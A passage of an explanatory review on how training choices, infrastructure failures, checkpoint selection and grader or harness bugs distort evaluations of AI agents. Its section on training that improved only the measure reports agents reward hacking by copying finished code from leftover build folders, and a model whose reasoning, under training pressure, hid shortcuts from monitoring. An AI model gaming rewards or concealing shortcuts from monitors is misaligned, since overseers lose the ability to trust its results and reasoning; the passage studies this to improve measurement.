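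Longer training does not explain this result, because all the runs had about 155 optimiser steps. Wu and colleagues kept the number of updates roughly equal by making fewer passes through the larger datasets, so the model with 2,000 prompts repeated each prompt less often. Over-fitting through repetition would instead have made transfer worst at 100 prompts.

The reward schedule is another possible explanation. These runs began with a detailed reward that gave credit for each satisfied constraint, switched to a coarser one after two passes through the data, and rewarded only complete success after four. With 1,000 prompts, the detailed reward covers about 62 of the 155 steps. With 2,000 prompts, two passes take 125 steps, so unless the switching points were adjusted for the longer passes, the model trained on the detailed reward for four-fifths of the run and never reached the last stage.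 In a separate experiment, a model of the same size trained only on the detailed reward averaged 31.6% on the factual questions, close to the 32.2% here, but it did worse than this model on travel planning, at 47.0%.

Each amount of data has only one result, and the averages at 200 and 500 prompts were 33.4% and 33.6%, so variation between seeds could also explain part of the drop. None of these tests involved failing tools, but they show that holding one kind of length fixed can change something else. Testing only on the training task would not have revealed the drop.

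### Restarts under new rules

Teams often change a run while it is under way, usually because something has gone wrong. In the first stage of *Maco-RL*, the reward on office tasks collapsed repeatedly, partly because the language model used as a grader was too lenient about invalid tool calls. Zhang and colleagues responded by checking more strictly whether calls had executed and by ending an episode with zero reward at the first malformed call. At step 130 they halved the text allowed in an office episode and cut the turn limit from 150 to 50. After these changes, training was stable from step 170 to step 270.

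The resulting model depends on all these regimes and their order. A fresh copy trained under the final rules from the start might be a better agent, because it would never pick up the bad habits, but it might also be worse. If a model makes malformed calls in nearly every episode early in training, strict rules give whole groups of episodes a reward of zero, and the model learns nothing from those groups. The lenient period may have helped the original model get past that stage.

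The new rule on malformed calls could also affect robustness directly. An agent whose episode ends at its first malformed call learns to avoid such calls, but it gets no practice in reading the error message and correcting the call. It would need that skill if a service renamed a parameter, because calls using the old name would fail. A test of the final model with renamed parameters would measure the combined effect of this rule and everything else in the run.

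The overall score rose from 54.2 to 60.1 in the second stage of training, which changed several things at once. Zhang and colleagues credit the larger and more varied set of tasks, but the model also trained for longer, with a lower limit on text length in code and terminal tasks, an explicit penalty for malformed office tool calls, and more frequent updates to the copy of the model that generates the episodes. To isolate the effect of the new tasks, the team would have to train a second copy of the stage-one model on only the old tasks, with the same rules and number of steps as stage two.

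Starting both arms from a common checkpoint is a good way to handle a messy training history. Zhang and colleagues did this when they compared mixed updates with updates on one kind of task at a time. Both copies had gone through the same rule changes, so those changes could not explain why only one collapsed. If a team has to change a setting after the arms have split, it can make the same change in the other arm at the same step. Otherwise, both the repair and the outage that led to it are confounds, and only a design that varies length and outage separately can distinguish their effects.

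### How the choice of checkpoint favours one arm

A training run produces many checkpoints, and the team has to choose which one to test. Suppose one arm trains with injected faults and the other without, and each team member picks the checkpoint that scores best on validation tasks in the arm's own environment. In the invented example below, training with faults has no effect, and both arms produce the same three models.

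| Checkpoint | Success without faults | Success under faults |
|---|---|---|
| Step 100 | 58% | 46% |
| Step 150 | 62% | 42% |
| Step 200 | 60% | 44% |

The first arm uses the checkpoint from step 100, chosen by validation with faults, and the second uses the checkpoint from step 150, chosen by validation without faults. In the final test with faults, the first arm scores 46% and the second scores 42%, and the whole difference comes from the choice of checkpoint.

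Using the same validation set for both arms removes this error, but the contents of the set still matter. The set may contain timeouts that one arm's checkpoints handle very differently from each other, while the other arm's checkpoints all handle them alike. In that case, only the first arm can gain much from selecting a checkpoint by its validation score. An unplanned outage during validation can also give a good checkpoint a bad score.

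The number of checkpoints also matters, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually inflated by luck. Wu and colleagues chose checkpoints by their scores on 180 validation tasks. If the true success rate is near 50%, a score on 180 tasks has a standard deviation of about 3.7 points from chance alone. If ten checkpoints were equally good and their scores varied independently, the highest score would exceed the true rate by 5.7 points on average. With twenty checkpoints, the excess would be 7 points. Real checkpoints are tested on the same tasks, so their scores tend to rise and fall together and the excess is smaller. Wu and colleagues then tested the chosen checkpoint on 1,000 different tasks, so their reported score doesn't include this excess. Peak scores taken directly from a benchmark, like the 80.3% and 76.5% on office tasks above, still include it.

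Even when runs are compared at the same step, the size of the difference can depend on which step is chosen. Zhang and colleagues compared drawing training tasks uniformly with favouring tasks that the model solved occasionally. The second method led at every test, by 7.3 points at step 5, 3.6 at step 10, 5.1 at step 15, 1.7 at step 20 and 3.1 at step 25. The 95% interval for the last difference runs from −2.2 to 8.5 points. Reporting only the step-5 result would have made the advantage look much stronger than the full series does.

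In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz studied image classifiers that have to work on kinds of pictures absent from their training. They argued that a method is incomplete without a stated rule for choosing the model. When they implemented ordinary training carefully and applied the same selection rules to it as to the specialised methods, it did about as well as the best of them. Some published advantages had apparently depended on weaker baselines or different selection rules. Likewise, an agent trained without faults should get as much tuning, as many checkpoints to choose from and the same selection rule as the agents it is compared with. Jayadas and colleagues gave their arms equal numbers of checkpoints by considering only the first 180 steps.

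### Training that improved only the measure

A longer run also gives an agent more time to find ways of earning reward without doing the task. In one early run, Zhang and colleagues found that in 12% of feature-writing episodes, and in 43% of those that earned a reward, the agent had recovered the finished code from copies left in the environment, such as old build folders. They removed the copies because otherwise part of any rise in the training score would have come from the agent getting better at searching for answers.

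Training can also hide shortcuts without removing them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run that acted directly on the model's written reasoning and was not part of any production model (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). Over the course of training, words to do with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, so a team that monitored only those words would have concluded that the model was behaving better. But features of the solutions that point to shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

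A rough calculation shows how much the word count overstated the fall in openly mentioned shortcuts. If shortcuts increased in line with those features, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. The number taken silently would have risen from 11 to 46, and the number mentioned openly would have fallen from 89 to 80. That is a fall of about a tenth, while use of the words fell by 61%.

Google also had a comparable run from after it removed the visibility of the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. Since longer training alone did not stop the model from mentioning shortcuts, the pressure on the reasoning probably did. The 26% rise in suspicious solutions needs the same check, because shortcuts can become more common during training even without that pressure.

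Pressure of this kind could also unintentionally distort a measure of robustness. Suppose a grader scores an agent's messages for helpfulness and marks down any that mention a failed tool. Training then makes such mentions rarer. A team that counts them to estimate how often faults disrupt the agent will see a steady improvement, even if just as many calls fail and the agent completes no more tasks. Comparing the count with the harness's log of failed calls and the final state of the database would reveal the error, because neither depends on how the agent describes its work.

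## Machine limits and service failures during evaluation

Outages and crashes also affect the tests that compare agents after training. An episode can fail even though the agent made no mistake, because its machine ran out of memory, the harness set too short a deadline, or the connection to the server running the model failed. In a robustness test, these failures mix with the ones evaluators inject on purpose.

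### How a shortage becomes a failed task

Evaluators usually run each episode in a container. The software that manages containers has two memory settings, the amount it reserves for a container and the limit at which it kills the container. If a program the agent started exceeds the limit, even briefly, the agent can lose its whole environment and all its work.

A deadline turns many other problems into failures. Suppose an agent has 900 seconds for a task, calls the model 40 times and spends 200 seconds running commands. If each reply takes 15 seconds, the agent finishes after 800 seconds. If the model's server is busy and each reply takes 20 seconds, the agent needs 1,000 seconds and the harness stops it. Rate limits can also make an agent run out of time, because the model's provider refuses requests above a certain number per minute, and the time the harness spends waiting and retrying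 counts toward the deadline.

In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) saw in their logs that slow replies and retries left less time for solving the task. They also saw that running several tasks on one machine split its network bandwidth, which slowed the software downloads that nearly every task needed.

Service failures can lower a score even without a tight deadline. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, put the same science questions to the same open models through different providers. Some providers rejected requests because of rate limits, some returned empty or truncated replies, and a few replies took longer than ten minutes. If a request kept failing after up to three retries, Epoch AI counted the question as wrong, which lowered the model's score. It used this rule only to compare providers.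 For its regular benchmark results, it normally clears such errors before reporting a score.

An agent may hit a limit that the evaluators did not mean to set. In one setting of *AOS-Bench* (2026), which tests how agents manage changing workloads, a limit on single requests to the sandbox ended all 15 of the longest trials after about 14,400 seconds, although the agents were supposed to have up to 43,200 seconds to work. Another limit, on grading time, appeared in no configuration file and was evident only from 54 trials whose grading stopped at exactly 10,801 seconds.

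### Anthropic's experiment with resource limits

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measures how much resource limits affect scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The benchmark has 89 tasks, such as compiling software or fitting a statistical model, that agents solve by typing commands. It recommends memory and processor capacity for each task. Anthropic's engineers had noticed that their scores did not match the public leaderboard and that as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors. Their system reserved exactly the recommended resources and killed any container that exceeded them, whereas the leaderboard's system tolerated temporary excesses.

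They then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no cap. The Claude model, harness and tasks stayed the same.

| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Success, compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | no detectable change (p = 0.40) |
| No cap | 0.5% | about 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

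A p-value of 0.40 means that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 40% of the time if the extra resources had no effect on success. The drop in errors from 5.8% to 2.1% was very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). Anthropic's explanation is that most of the crashed episodes would have failed anyway, because the agent hit the memory limit while exploring and was never close to a solution.

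The p-value alone doesn't establish this. If the rescued episodes had succeeded 60% of the time, the 3.7-point drop in errors would have raised the success rate by about 2.2 points. Scores in this range of settings differed by just under two points, which Anthropic could not distinguish from noise. Anthropic's explanation therefore rests mainly on what the engineers saw in the crashed episodes.

When resources were raised above three times the recommended amount, infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 points, while success rose by almost 4. Even if every avoided error had become a success, more than two points of the rise must have come from episodes that would have ended without an infrastructure error. The extra resources let the agent use approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large packages or running heavy test suites.

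One task asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Some AI models first install the usual Python packages for data science. This works with a generous memory limit, but with a tight one the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of the solution. Other AI models write the mathematics themselves using only Python's standard library, which needs far less memory.

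The score therefore measures something different above roughly the threefold mark. Below that mark, extra memory mostly prevents crashes that reveal little about the agent. Above it, the benchmark increasingly measures what the agent can do with plenty of hardware, and an agent that always uses resource-intensive tools loses its disadvantage. Either test can be useful, but when two agents run under different limits, the difference between their scores partly reflects those limits.

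Whether running out of memory counts as an infrastructure error also depends on the purpose of the test. In *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents have to make scientific programs run faster on a machine of fixed size, and the benchmark scores running out of memory as the agent's failure.

Anthropic found a smaller effect on SWE-bench, which tests models on software bugs. It used 227 problems with ten attempts at each and varied the memory up to five times the baseline. Scores rose with memory, but only by 1.54 points in total, probably because these tasks need less of it. On Terminal-Bench, other Anthropic models showed an effect in the same direction, but its size varied. The engineers also had the impression that pass rates changed with the time of day, perhaps because the model's servers were slower at busy times, but they did not measure this.

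Gupta and colleagues tested models from several companies on Terminal-Bench 2.0, running each model five times with the benchmark's memory and time limits and five times without them. Removing the limits typically raised scores by 5 to 10 points, but some models gained much more than others.

| Model | Success with limits | Success without limits | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7% | 74.6% | 11.9 points |
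| GPT-5.2-codex | 68.8% | 73.7% | 4.9 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.9% | 83.1% | 9.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 41.8% | 42.5% | 0.7 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.6% | 66.3% | 2.7 points |

GPT-5.2-codex leads GPT-5.2 by six points with limits but trails it by one point without them. The 95% intervals extend 3.5 to 4.6 points on either side of each score, so chance may account for part of this reversal. The experiment removed both kinds of limit at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

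### Deadlines and slower agents

*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) varied the time limit on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a repaired version of Terminal-Bench. Under the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex harness than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's own harness. With limits up to 32 times as long, this gap closed, and a 30-point gap for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini shrank to 5 points. Most of Codex's advantage was therefore speed. Speed matters to anyone waiting for the result, but it doesn't mean that the model could solve more tasks in Codex.

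More than half of the failed trials in this study ended at the time limit. The share ranged from 18% in Google's Gemini CLI harness to 68% in Claude Code. A trial that times out can still pass, because the harness grades whatever the agent has left behind. Of the timed-out trials that it graded, 11.8% passed.

The same limit can affect one agent much more than another. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a time limit stopped 12.6% of a large model's runs and 0.3% of a small model's, on different hardware. Making the large model's agent faster could raise its score without improving its solutions, while the small model's agent could gain almost nothing this way. Comparing how one change affects the two models would therefore mix its effect on speed with its effect on solution quality.

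Training can make two versions of the same model differ in episode length. In *Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), AI agents built reinforcement learning systems and used them to train GLM-4.7-Flash on programming tasks in a terminal. The trained models' episodes were longer. In one run, the average rose from 19.4 turns to 29.6 on held-out tasks. In another, the share of episodes with more than 60 turns rose from 2.7% to 12.6%.

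The evaluators tested every model on 73 tasks with a limit of 600 seconds. The untrained model solved 32 tasks and never reached the limit. Most of the trained checkpoints timed out on between 4 and 22 tasks, and the one that solved the most tasks solved 50 and timed out on 17. A longer limit would not have changed the untrained model's result, but it might have let that checkpoint finish some of those 17 tasks. The measured gain of 18 tasks therefore probably underestimates what training added.

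A deadline can distort a fault test in the same way. Suppose the untrained model takes 300 seconds to complete a task and the trained model takes 500, and an injected tool fault adds 120 seconds of waiting and retrying to each. They recover equally well, but the untrained model finishes in 420 seconds, while the trained model would need 620 and runs out of time. Training appears to have made the model less robust, when it only made the model slower. If the difference disappears under a longer limit, the deadline caused it.

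### Lost episodes as missing data

When an infrastructure error destroys an episode, the evaluators don't know whether the agent would have succeeded. Any score they calculate therefore depends on an assumption about the missing result.

Take an invented test of 500 tasks in which an outage destroys 30 episodes and the agent succeeds in 300 of the other 470.

| Treatment of the 30 lost episodes | Calculation | Score |
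|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 300 / 500 | 60.0% |
| Drop them | 300 / 470 | 63.8% |
| Count them as successes | 330 / 500 | 66.0% |

The score without the outage would have been between 60% and 66%. In general, with *n* tasks, *s* successes and *m* lost episodes, the score lies between *s*/*n* and (*s* + *m*)/*n*, a range whose width is the share of episodes lost. Dropping the lost tasks gives a figure within this range and amounts to assuming that the agent would have solved them at the same rate as the rest, which here means about 19 of the 30.

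Suppose a second agent completes all 500 episodes and succeeds in 310, or 62%. The first agent scores higher than the second if the evaluators drop its 30 lost episodes, but lower if they count them as failures. It would have needed more than 10 successes in those episodes to be ahead, which is likely if the outage struck at random. If the lost episodes were hard ones that the agent solves only a quarter of the time, it would have gained 7 or 8 successes and stayed behind.

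Lost episodes are often on harder tasks, because those episodes run longer and are more likely to crash. Suppose two equally good agents each solve 70% of 400 easy tasks and 20% of 100 hard ones, so both should score 60%. An outage destroys 30 of the first agent's episodes, all on hard tasks, which removes about 6 successes and leaves 294. If the evaluators drop the lost tasks, the first agent scores 294 out of 470, or 62.6%, and the outage has given it a lead of 2.6 points.

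Comparing the agents only on the 470 tasks that both completed removes this error, since the second agent's score on them is also 62.6%. This restriction does not help if an agent's own behaviour determines which episodes are lost. An agent that gets stuck and keeps running until the machine crashes loses mainly episodes it was about to fail. Dropping those tasks for both agents still removes more failures from its record than from the other agent's.

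Some published evaluations have missing results of this kind. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure problems. Each model's score on the full set could vary by 4.6 points depending on how it would have done on the other 23. *CRANE* (2026) counted five Terminal-Bench tasks that would not launch reliably as failures for every model. This caps every score at 94.4% and slightly shrinks the differences between models, but cannot change their order on the 84 tasks that ran.

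All the lost runs in Accelerate Bench came from one agent, Claude Opus 5.5. The provider's safety system stopped three of its 32 runs because it flagged content related to cybersecurity or biology. The benchmark scores an agent by the average share of a program's running time that it eliminates. Opus 5.5 scores 59.4% if the stopped runs count as failures and 65.6% on the other 29 tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads the ranking with 67.4%. To match that, Opus 5.5 would have had to cut running time by about 85% on average in the three missing runs, roughly a sevenfold speed-up, which is possible but well above its typical result. Counting the stopped runs as failures makes sense for someone who would use the model for this work under the same safety system, but they are missing data for judging how well the model optimises programs.

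Gupta and colleagues count every infrastructure failure as a failure of the agent, because excluding these failures can inflate a score. Their rule prevents that inflation, but it can still favour an agent that was tested on a day with fewer infrastructure failures.

### Reruns and the rules for them

Rerunning a lost episode can recover the missing result, but choosing which episodes to rerun can introduce a new bias. Suppose an agent succeeds in 60% of 500 equally difficult tasks. In 75 of the episodes, a brief network error occurs without affecting the outcome, so 45 of them succeed and 30 fail. The team reads only the failures, finds the error messages in those 30 and reruns them. About 18 now succeed, and the score rises from 60% to 63.6%.

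The whole increase is an artefact, because the agent got a second chance only where it had failed. If the team had rerun all 75 episodes that had the error and used the new results, about 45 would again have succeeded and the score would have stayed near 60%. The bias is worse in a comparison if the team examines its own agent's failures more carefully than the baseline's.

An evaluation can set a rule before the test for which failures count. *InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents on operating computer systems, retries an episode without scoring it if the machine or the agent's software fails to start. Once the agent can act, every failure counts, including timeouts and damage the agent does to its own network connection. If the damage stops the grader from running, the score is zero. An agent therefore cannot get a second attempt by breaking its environment. However, a real outage in the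 middle of an episode also counts against the agent.

Liu and colleagues used a more forgiving rule in the first version of Accelerate Bench. They replaced runs interrupted by an interface or infrastructure failure, and chose which runs to score by completion time and status, never by result. The eight agents tested three times had 768 scored runs and 349 unscored runs with infrastructure, interface or grading problems. An interrupted run could also continue from its earlier history with a new eight-hour limit. In an earlier set of 91 such continuations, ten took more than eight hours in total, so those agents got extra time because they were interrupted.

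In a fault-injection test, the software has to distinguish planned faults from real ones, which it can do with a log of the injected faults. If it instead reruns every episode that contains a timeout message, it will discard the episodes that the test was designed to produce.

### Preventing unequal conditions

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify the guaranteed and the maximum resources separately for each task. The gap between them leaves room for short peaks in memory use, while the maximum still prevents an agent from solving tasks by brute force. Evaluators should set the two amounts close enough that scores under them differ by no more than noise. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a maximum of three times the recommended amount met this condition.

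Finding the right gap requires running the benchmark under several settings. A small experiment can also pass the test too easily because noisy scores hide real differences. Models respond very differently to limits, so a gap that suits one may not suit another.

The machine must also have the spare memory, since it can run out if several containers use their maximum at once. *TenonAgent* (2026) is a system for running many agents on limited memory. When its scheduler let more than 8 GB of predicted memory demand build up at once, tasks finished no sooner and eventually fewer succeeded. Starting and stopping too many sandboxes at the same time caused timeouts. Evaluators who want reliable spare memory must therefore run fewer episodes in parallel or pay for more machines.

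An outage that happens while only one agent is running can bias a comparison even if both agents have the same limits. Suppose two agents both succeed 60% of the time, and a team tests the first on Monday and the second on Tuesday. An outage on Monday destroys 30 of the first agent's 500 episodes. If the team counts lost episodes as failures, the first agent scores about 56.4% and the second 60%. If the team had interleaved the runs, testing both agents on each task at about the same time and in random order, each agent would have lost about 15 episodes and scored about 58.2%, which is too low but still allows a fair comparison.

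Interleaving requires both models to be available at the same time, which can double the hardware needed for models that the team runs itself. The agents can also interfere with each other if they share a machine or a rate limit, for example when one starts a large download. Using separate machines of the same type avoids part of this problem. An outage at a provider that serves only one of the models affects only that model under any schedule, so the interrupted episodes still need a rerun rule.

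Anthropic also suggests running the test at several times and on several days, which makes the result depend less on conditions at any one time but delays the answer. For its reported Terminal-Bench results for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic guaranteed the recommended resources, set the maximum at three times that amount, and ran each task 5 to 15 times in staggered batches, according to Buchanan and colleagues. For results without such documentation, Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard differences of less than three points.

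## Scoring and harness errors that look like differences between agents

A score can be wrong even if every machine works and no episode is lost. After an episode ends, the harness triggers the grader, records what happened and combines the results. Later versions of the software may grade the same episode again. A mistake at any of these steps usually produces a believable number and no error message.

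### Episodes that never reach the grader

TAU-bench Airline is a customer-service benchmark of 50 tasks in which an agent changes flight reservations while a language model plays the customer. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) published results for nine models, each run in two agent programs. Tool-Calling was written for this benchmark, while the Generalist handles many kinds of task. On the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database, the Generalist scored 13 points lower than Tool-Calling, which suggests that making an agent general greatly reduces its accuracy. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes HAL's shared harness, which is meant to eliminate common bugs, and warns that agent programs can fail silently and score too low.

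*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) traced the gap between the Generalist and Tool-Calling agents to the grader. TAU-bench grades an episode only if the agent transfers the customer to a human or the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The Generalist often did its work, sent a closing message and exited before receiving that signal. The harness then recorded a zero without checking the database. It graded 98% of Tool-Calling's episodes but only 51% of the Generalist's.

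Liu replayed the recorded actions of the ungraded episodes in the benchmark's environment and applied its own grading rule, without running any model. The Generalist's success rate over all its runs rose from 30% to 43%, while Tool-Calling's barely changed, which closed the 13-point gap between them. The two agents tie only on average, and results differ considerably between models, as these five show.

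| Model | Tool-Calling, all graded | Generalist, as published | Generalist, all graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49% | 52% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 34% | 43% |
| o4-mini | 41% | 18% | 38% |
| o3 | 49% | 20% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22% | 20% | 32% |

Each Generalist figure is based on 40 to 82 episodes, so differences of a few points mean little. The Generalist still trails with seven of the nine models, mostly by small amounts.

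Most of the Generalist's 13-point gain comes from tasks whose reference solution only reads the database. The benchmark counts such a task as passed whenever the database is unchanged, so an agent that did nothing could pass. On tasks that require a change, the Generalist's success rate rose only from 28% to 33%. The evidence is stronger on these tasks, because all 23 newly passed episodes contain the required change among the agent's own calls. The audit therefore shows that the two programs do equally well under the benchmark's rule, but not that they help customers equally well.

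The same error could hide a robustness gap. Suppose an agent completes 60% of its tasks when its tools work and 40% when they fail. The tool failures also change how its conversations end, so half its episodes reach the grader when the tools work and three quarters when they fail. If graded and ungraded episodes succeed equally often, the published score is 30% in both conditions, and the agent appears unaffected by the faults.

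### Rules, keywords and judges

A grader can run without error and still give the wrong verdict. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compares official verdicts with human judgement on four tool-calling benchmarks. The official verdict was wrong in 9.8% of cases on the retail tasks of τ²-bench, TAU-bench's successor, and in 30.5% on LiveMCPBench. One agent made all five expected calls and left the database in the right state, but failed because its reply lacked the string "1628". Another agent passed after handing the customer to a human without processing the two order returns the customer wanted. In a fault test, a grader that makes the second mistake would reward an agent for giving up.

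Keyword scoring can credit an agent for mentioning tools without calling them. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (Santillana, 2026) compared two small Spanish-language security models that scored 0.660 and 0.650 on a keyword-based measure of tool use. When the test instead required a properly formed call, on six examples from the models' own training data, the first model produced one every time and the second never did. The keyword scorer had apparently credited the second model for mentioning tools in ordinary prose.

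Counting mentions of a problem is an equally poor way to tell whether an agent noticed a fault. In Kraishan's fault-injection trials, agents treated a silent wrong value as a problem 58.8% of the time, but they also reported problems that did not exist 26.8% of the time. If such false alarms are just as common among agents that miss a fault, the share *d* that really noticed it satisfies

d + 0.268(1 − d) = 0.588

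which gives *d* ≈ 0.44. On this assumption, a quarter of the apparent detections were false alarms that happened to coincide with a fault.

Many evaluations use a language model to judge an agent's behaviour. The prompts in *AgentCheck* (2026) tell the judge that a tool returned a faulty result, then ask whether the agent indicated that something was wrong. A judge that has been told about the fault may count a vague remark as detecting it. Another prompt asks whether the agent communicated uncertainty, and tells the judge to look for hedges and caveats. An agent that ends every answer with a stock caveat could pass this test without detecting any fault.

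Pairing each faulted run with the fault-free run it came from exposes this kind of error. *trajectory-judge* (2026) uses this pairing to test judges. When faults left the agent's reply unchanged, a judge that read only the request and the reply flagged faulted runs no more often than clean ones, so its apparent detection rate was just its false-alarm rate. A judge told to check each step flagged all of these faults and none of 100 clean runs. The experiment covered one test environment and two judge models, so the perfect score may not carry over, but the pairing works for any judge.

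Judges also disagree about what an agent did. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, had two models sort 216 runs with injected faults into behaviours such as retry loops, drifting from the goal and fabrication. The judges chose the same category for 67% of runs. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, which Cohen's kappa corrects for:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

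A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Here κ was 0.58, which implies a chance agreement of about 21%. The same judges then compared each final answer with the true one and classified it as correct, fabricated or an honest report of failure. This time they agreed on 94% of runs, with a κ of 0.91. Having only three categories probably helped, but so did having a true answer to compare with.

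The second method is better for comparing how often agents succeed, but it doesn't show whether an agent noticed the fault, because an agent can reach the right answer by luck or from another source. In 118 of the 2,100 runs that Kaynar and colleagues set up with a fault, the agent never made the targeted call, so it could succeed without encountering the fault. A study of whether agents notice faults therefore needs a log of the faults that actually occurred as well as labels for the agents' behaviour.

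Two judge models can agree and still be wrong, because they can share a mistake. In *ToolFailBench* (2026), two judges agreed with each other (κ = 0.77) more than either did with a fixed rule (0.65 and 0.66). The rule sometimes marked an answer wrong when it used the correct value in different words. Combining the rule with the judges raised the average score of 19 models from 71.1% to 75.0%. Finding out which labels are right requires checking a sample by hand.

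### Logs that contain the grader's work

TAU-bench's grader checks a booking by resetting the database and carrying out the reference solution in the same environment that the agent used. The environment adds every action to one list, which HAL stored as the agent's actions. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of the 2,334 public airline records. 58 of them showed the complete reference solution even though the agent had called no tools.

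Such records can mislead anyone who studies behaviour after a fault. An agent that gave up at the first error might appear to have carried on and made every correct call. Removing the extra actions from the end of each record does not always help, because in some Generalist episodes they occur in the middle. Liu's first audit missed 73 graded episodes for this reason, and he later published a correction.

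HAL's costs had a different logging error. When one piece of software calls a model through another, the log can contain two entries for the same reply, and HAL counted both. The reported cost was exactly double in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46. HAL's page *TAU-bench Airline* listed one Claude Opus 4.1 run at $149.98, while the logged calls cost $74.99. Because only some costs were doubled, an agent could look more expensive than one that actually cost more. In a fault test, the same error could exaggerate the cost of recovery for some agents but not others.

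Liu reported the three HAL errors on September 3, 2026. On October 7 one of HAL's maintainers confirmed the errors, which the team had also found in its own stored records, and said that the leaderboard now carried notes about them. According to the notes, some costs are overstated, the Generalist's scores are lower bounds that readers should not compare directly with Tool-Calling's, and users must remove the reference actions from the records. As of November 3, the published costs and archived records had not changed, and TAU-bench's developers had not replied to a separate report about the code that mixes the two sets of actions.

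### Turning episodes into one number

Two teams can agree on what happened in every episode and still publish different scores. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) measures this effect by recalculating scores from saved results. Two agents ran on SWE-bench Verified with the same version of GPT-4o, but the first submitted no patch for 50 of the 500 problems and the second submitted none for 4. The second agent leads by 15.6 points if missing patches count as failures and by 13.3 points if they are left out. As with episodes lost to an outage, the right choice depends on why the patch is missing.

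The definition of success can matter more. On saved TAU-bench trajectories, switching between a grader that checks the final database and graders that compare the agent's calls with a reference list moved scores by as much as 16.9 points and reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A grader that requires the reference calls is a poor choice for a fault test because it will fail an agent that works around a broken tool. A grader that checks only the database would accept the workaround but could miss harmful or wasteful steps.

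Masters and colleagues found similar choices in training software. The Verifiers library gives a reward of zero when the reward function crashes, while TRL marks a missing reward as missing before it computes advantages. Scoring a crash as zero creates false failures that distort training, as described earlier for outages.

### Regrading old episodes with new software

When benchmark developers fix a grader, regrading saved episodes keeps old and new results comparable without running the agents again. Liu graded the same saved τ²-bench episodes with four versions of the benchmark's software. Version 1.0.1 corrected some grading errors in the banking tasks, and the developers announced the change and published the scores before and after. The fix moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth, although its episodes were the same.

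An earlier release changed the success criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. The changelog listed the repairs but not the fact that old and new scores were no longer comparable. Regrading four older files changed the verdict on 77 of 800 episodes, in both directions. Score changes ranged from −7 to +2.5 points, and two models swapped places. Anyone comparing a regraded agent with one that kept its old score would count this change as a difference between the agents.

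The largest error came from a check on an agent's name. In τ²-bench's telecoms tasks, the simulated customer also has tools, for example to change settings on a phone. In solo mode there is no customer, and the agent uses those tools itself. The regrading program detected this mode by looking for one agent name, but four files used a slightly different name. For those files, it rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools. Every replayed call to those tools failed, but the program only issued warnings and still printed a score. Scores fell by 59 to 82 points, in one case from 99% to 17%. A similar file with the expected name kept its original score, which suggests the name check was the cause.

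The tools were available when the four agents ran and went missing only in the replay, but to a reader who saw only the final numbers, the agents would look unable to cope with missing tools. An outside programmer had written a fix, but as of November 3 the developers had neither adopted it nor replied to Liu's report.

### Settings that change the episode itself

Settings that papers often leave out can change an agent's results before grading begins. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) while varying such settings. They had little effect on single requests but a large effect on conversations with several turns, where an early difference can change every later turn.

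| Setting | Effect on the multi-turn score |
|---|---|
| Random seed | up to about 3 points |
| Passing the history as separate messages instead of one block of text | about 6 to 8 points higher |
| Keeping the model's earlier reasoning in the history | about 2 to 5 points higher |
| Adding instructions to the system prompt, for Qwen3-4B | 14.5 points higher |

The system prompt holds the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. Qwen3-4B scored 22.7% with BFCL's default system prompt and 37.2% with a stronger one. The gain did not come from the extra length, since in a separate single run the model scored 22.9% with the default prompt, 23.6% with that prompt repeated twice, and 36.0% with just two of the stronger prompt's instructions added.

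After reinforcement learning, the model scored 39.4%, which is 16.7 points above the untrained model with the default prompt but only 2.2 points above it with the stronger prompt. Researchers who gave the stronger prompt only to their trained model would credit training with an improvement that came mostly from the prompt. Training can have a larger effect with the prompt held fixed. On ACEBench, another tool-calling benchmark, with the default prompt, a version of the model trained on more data scored 77.5% and the untrained model scored 65.4%.

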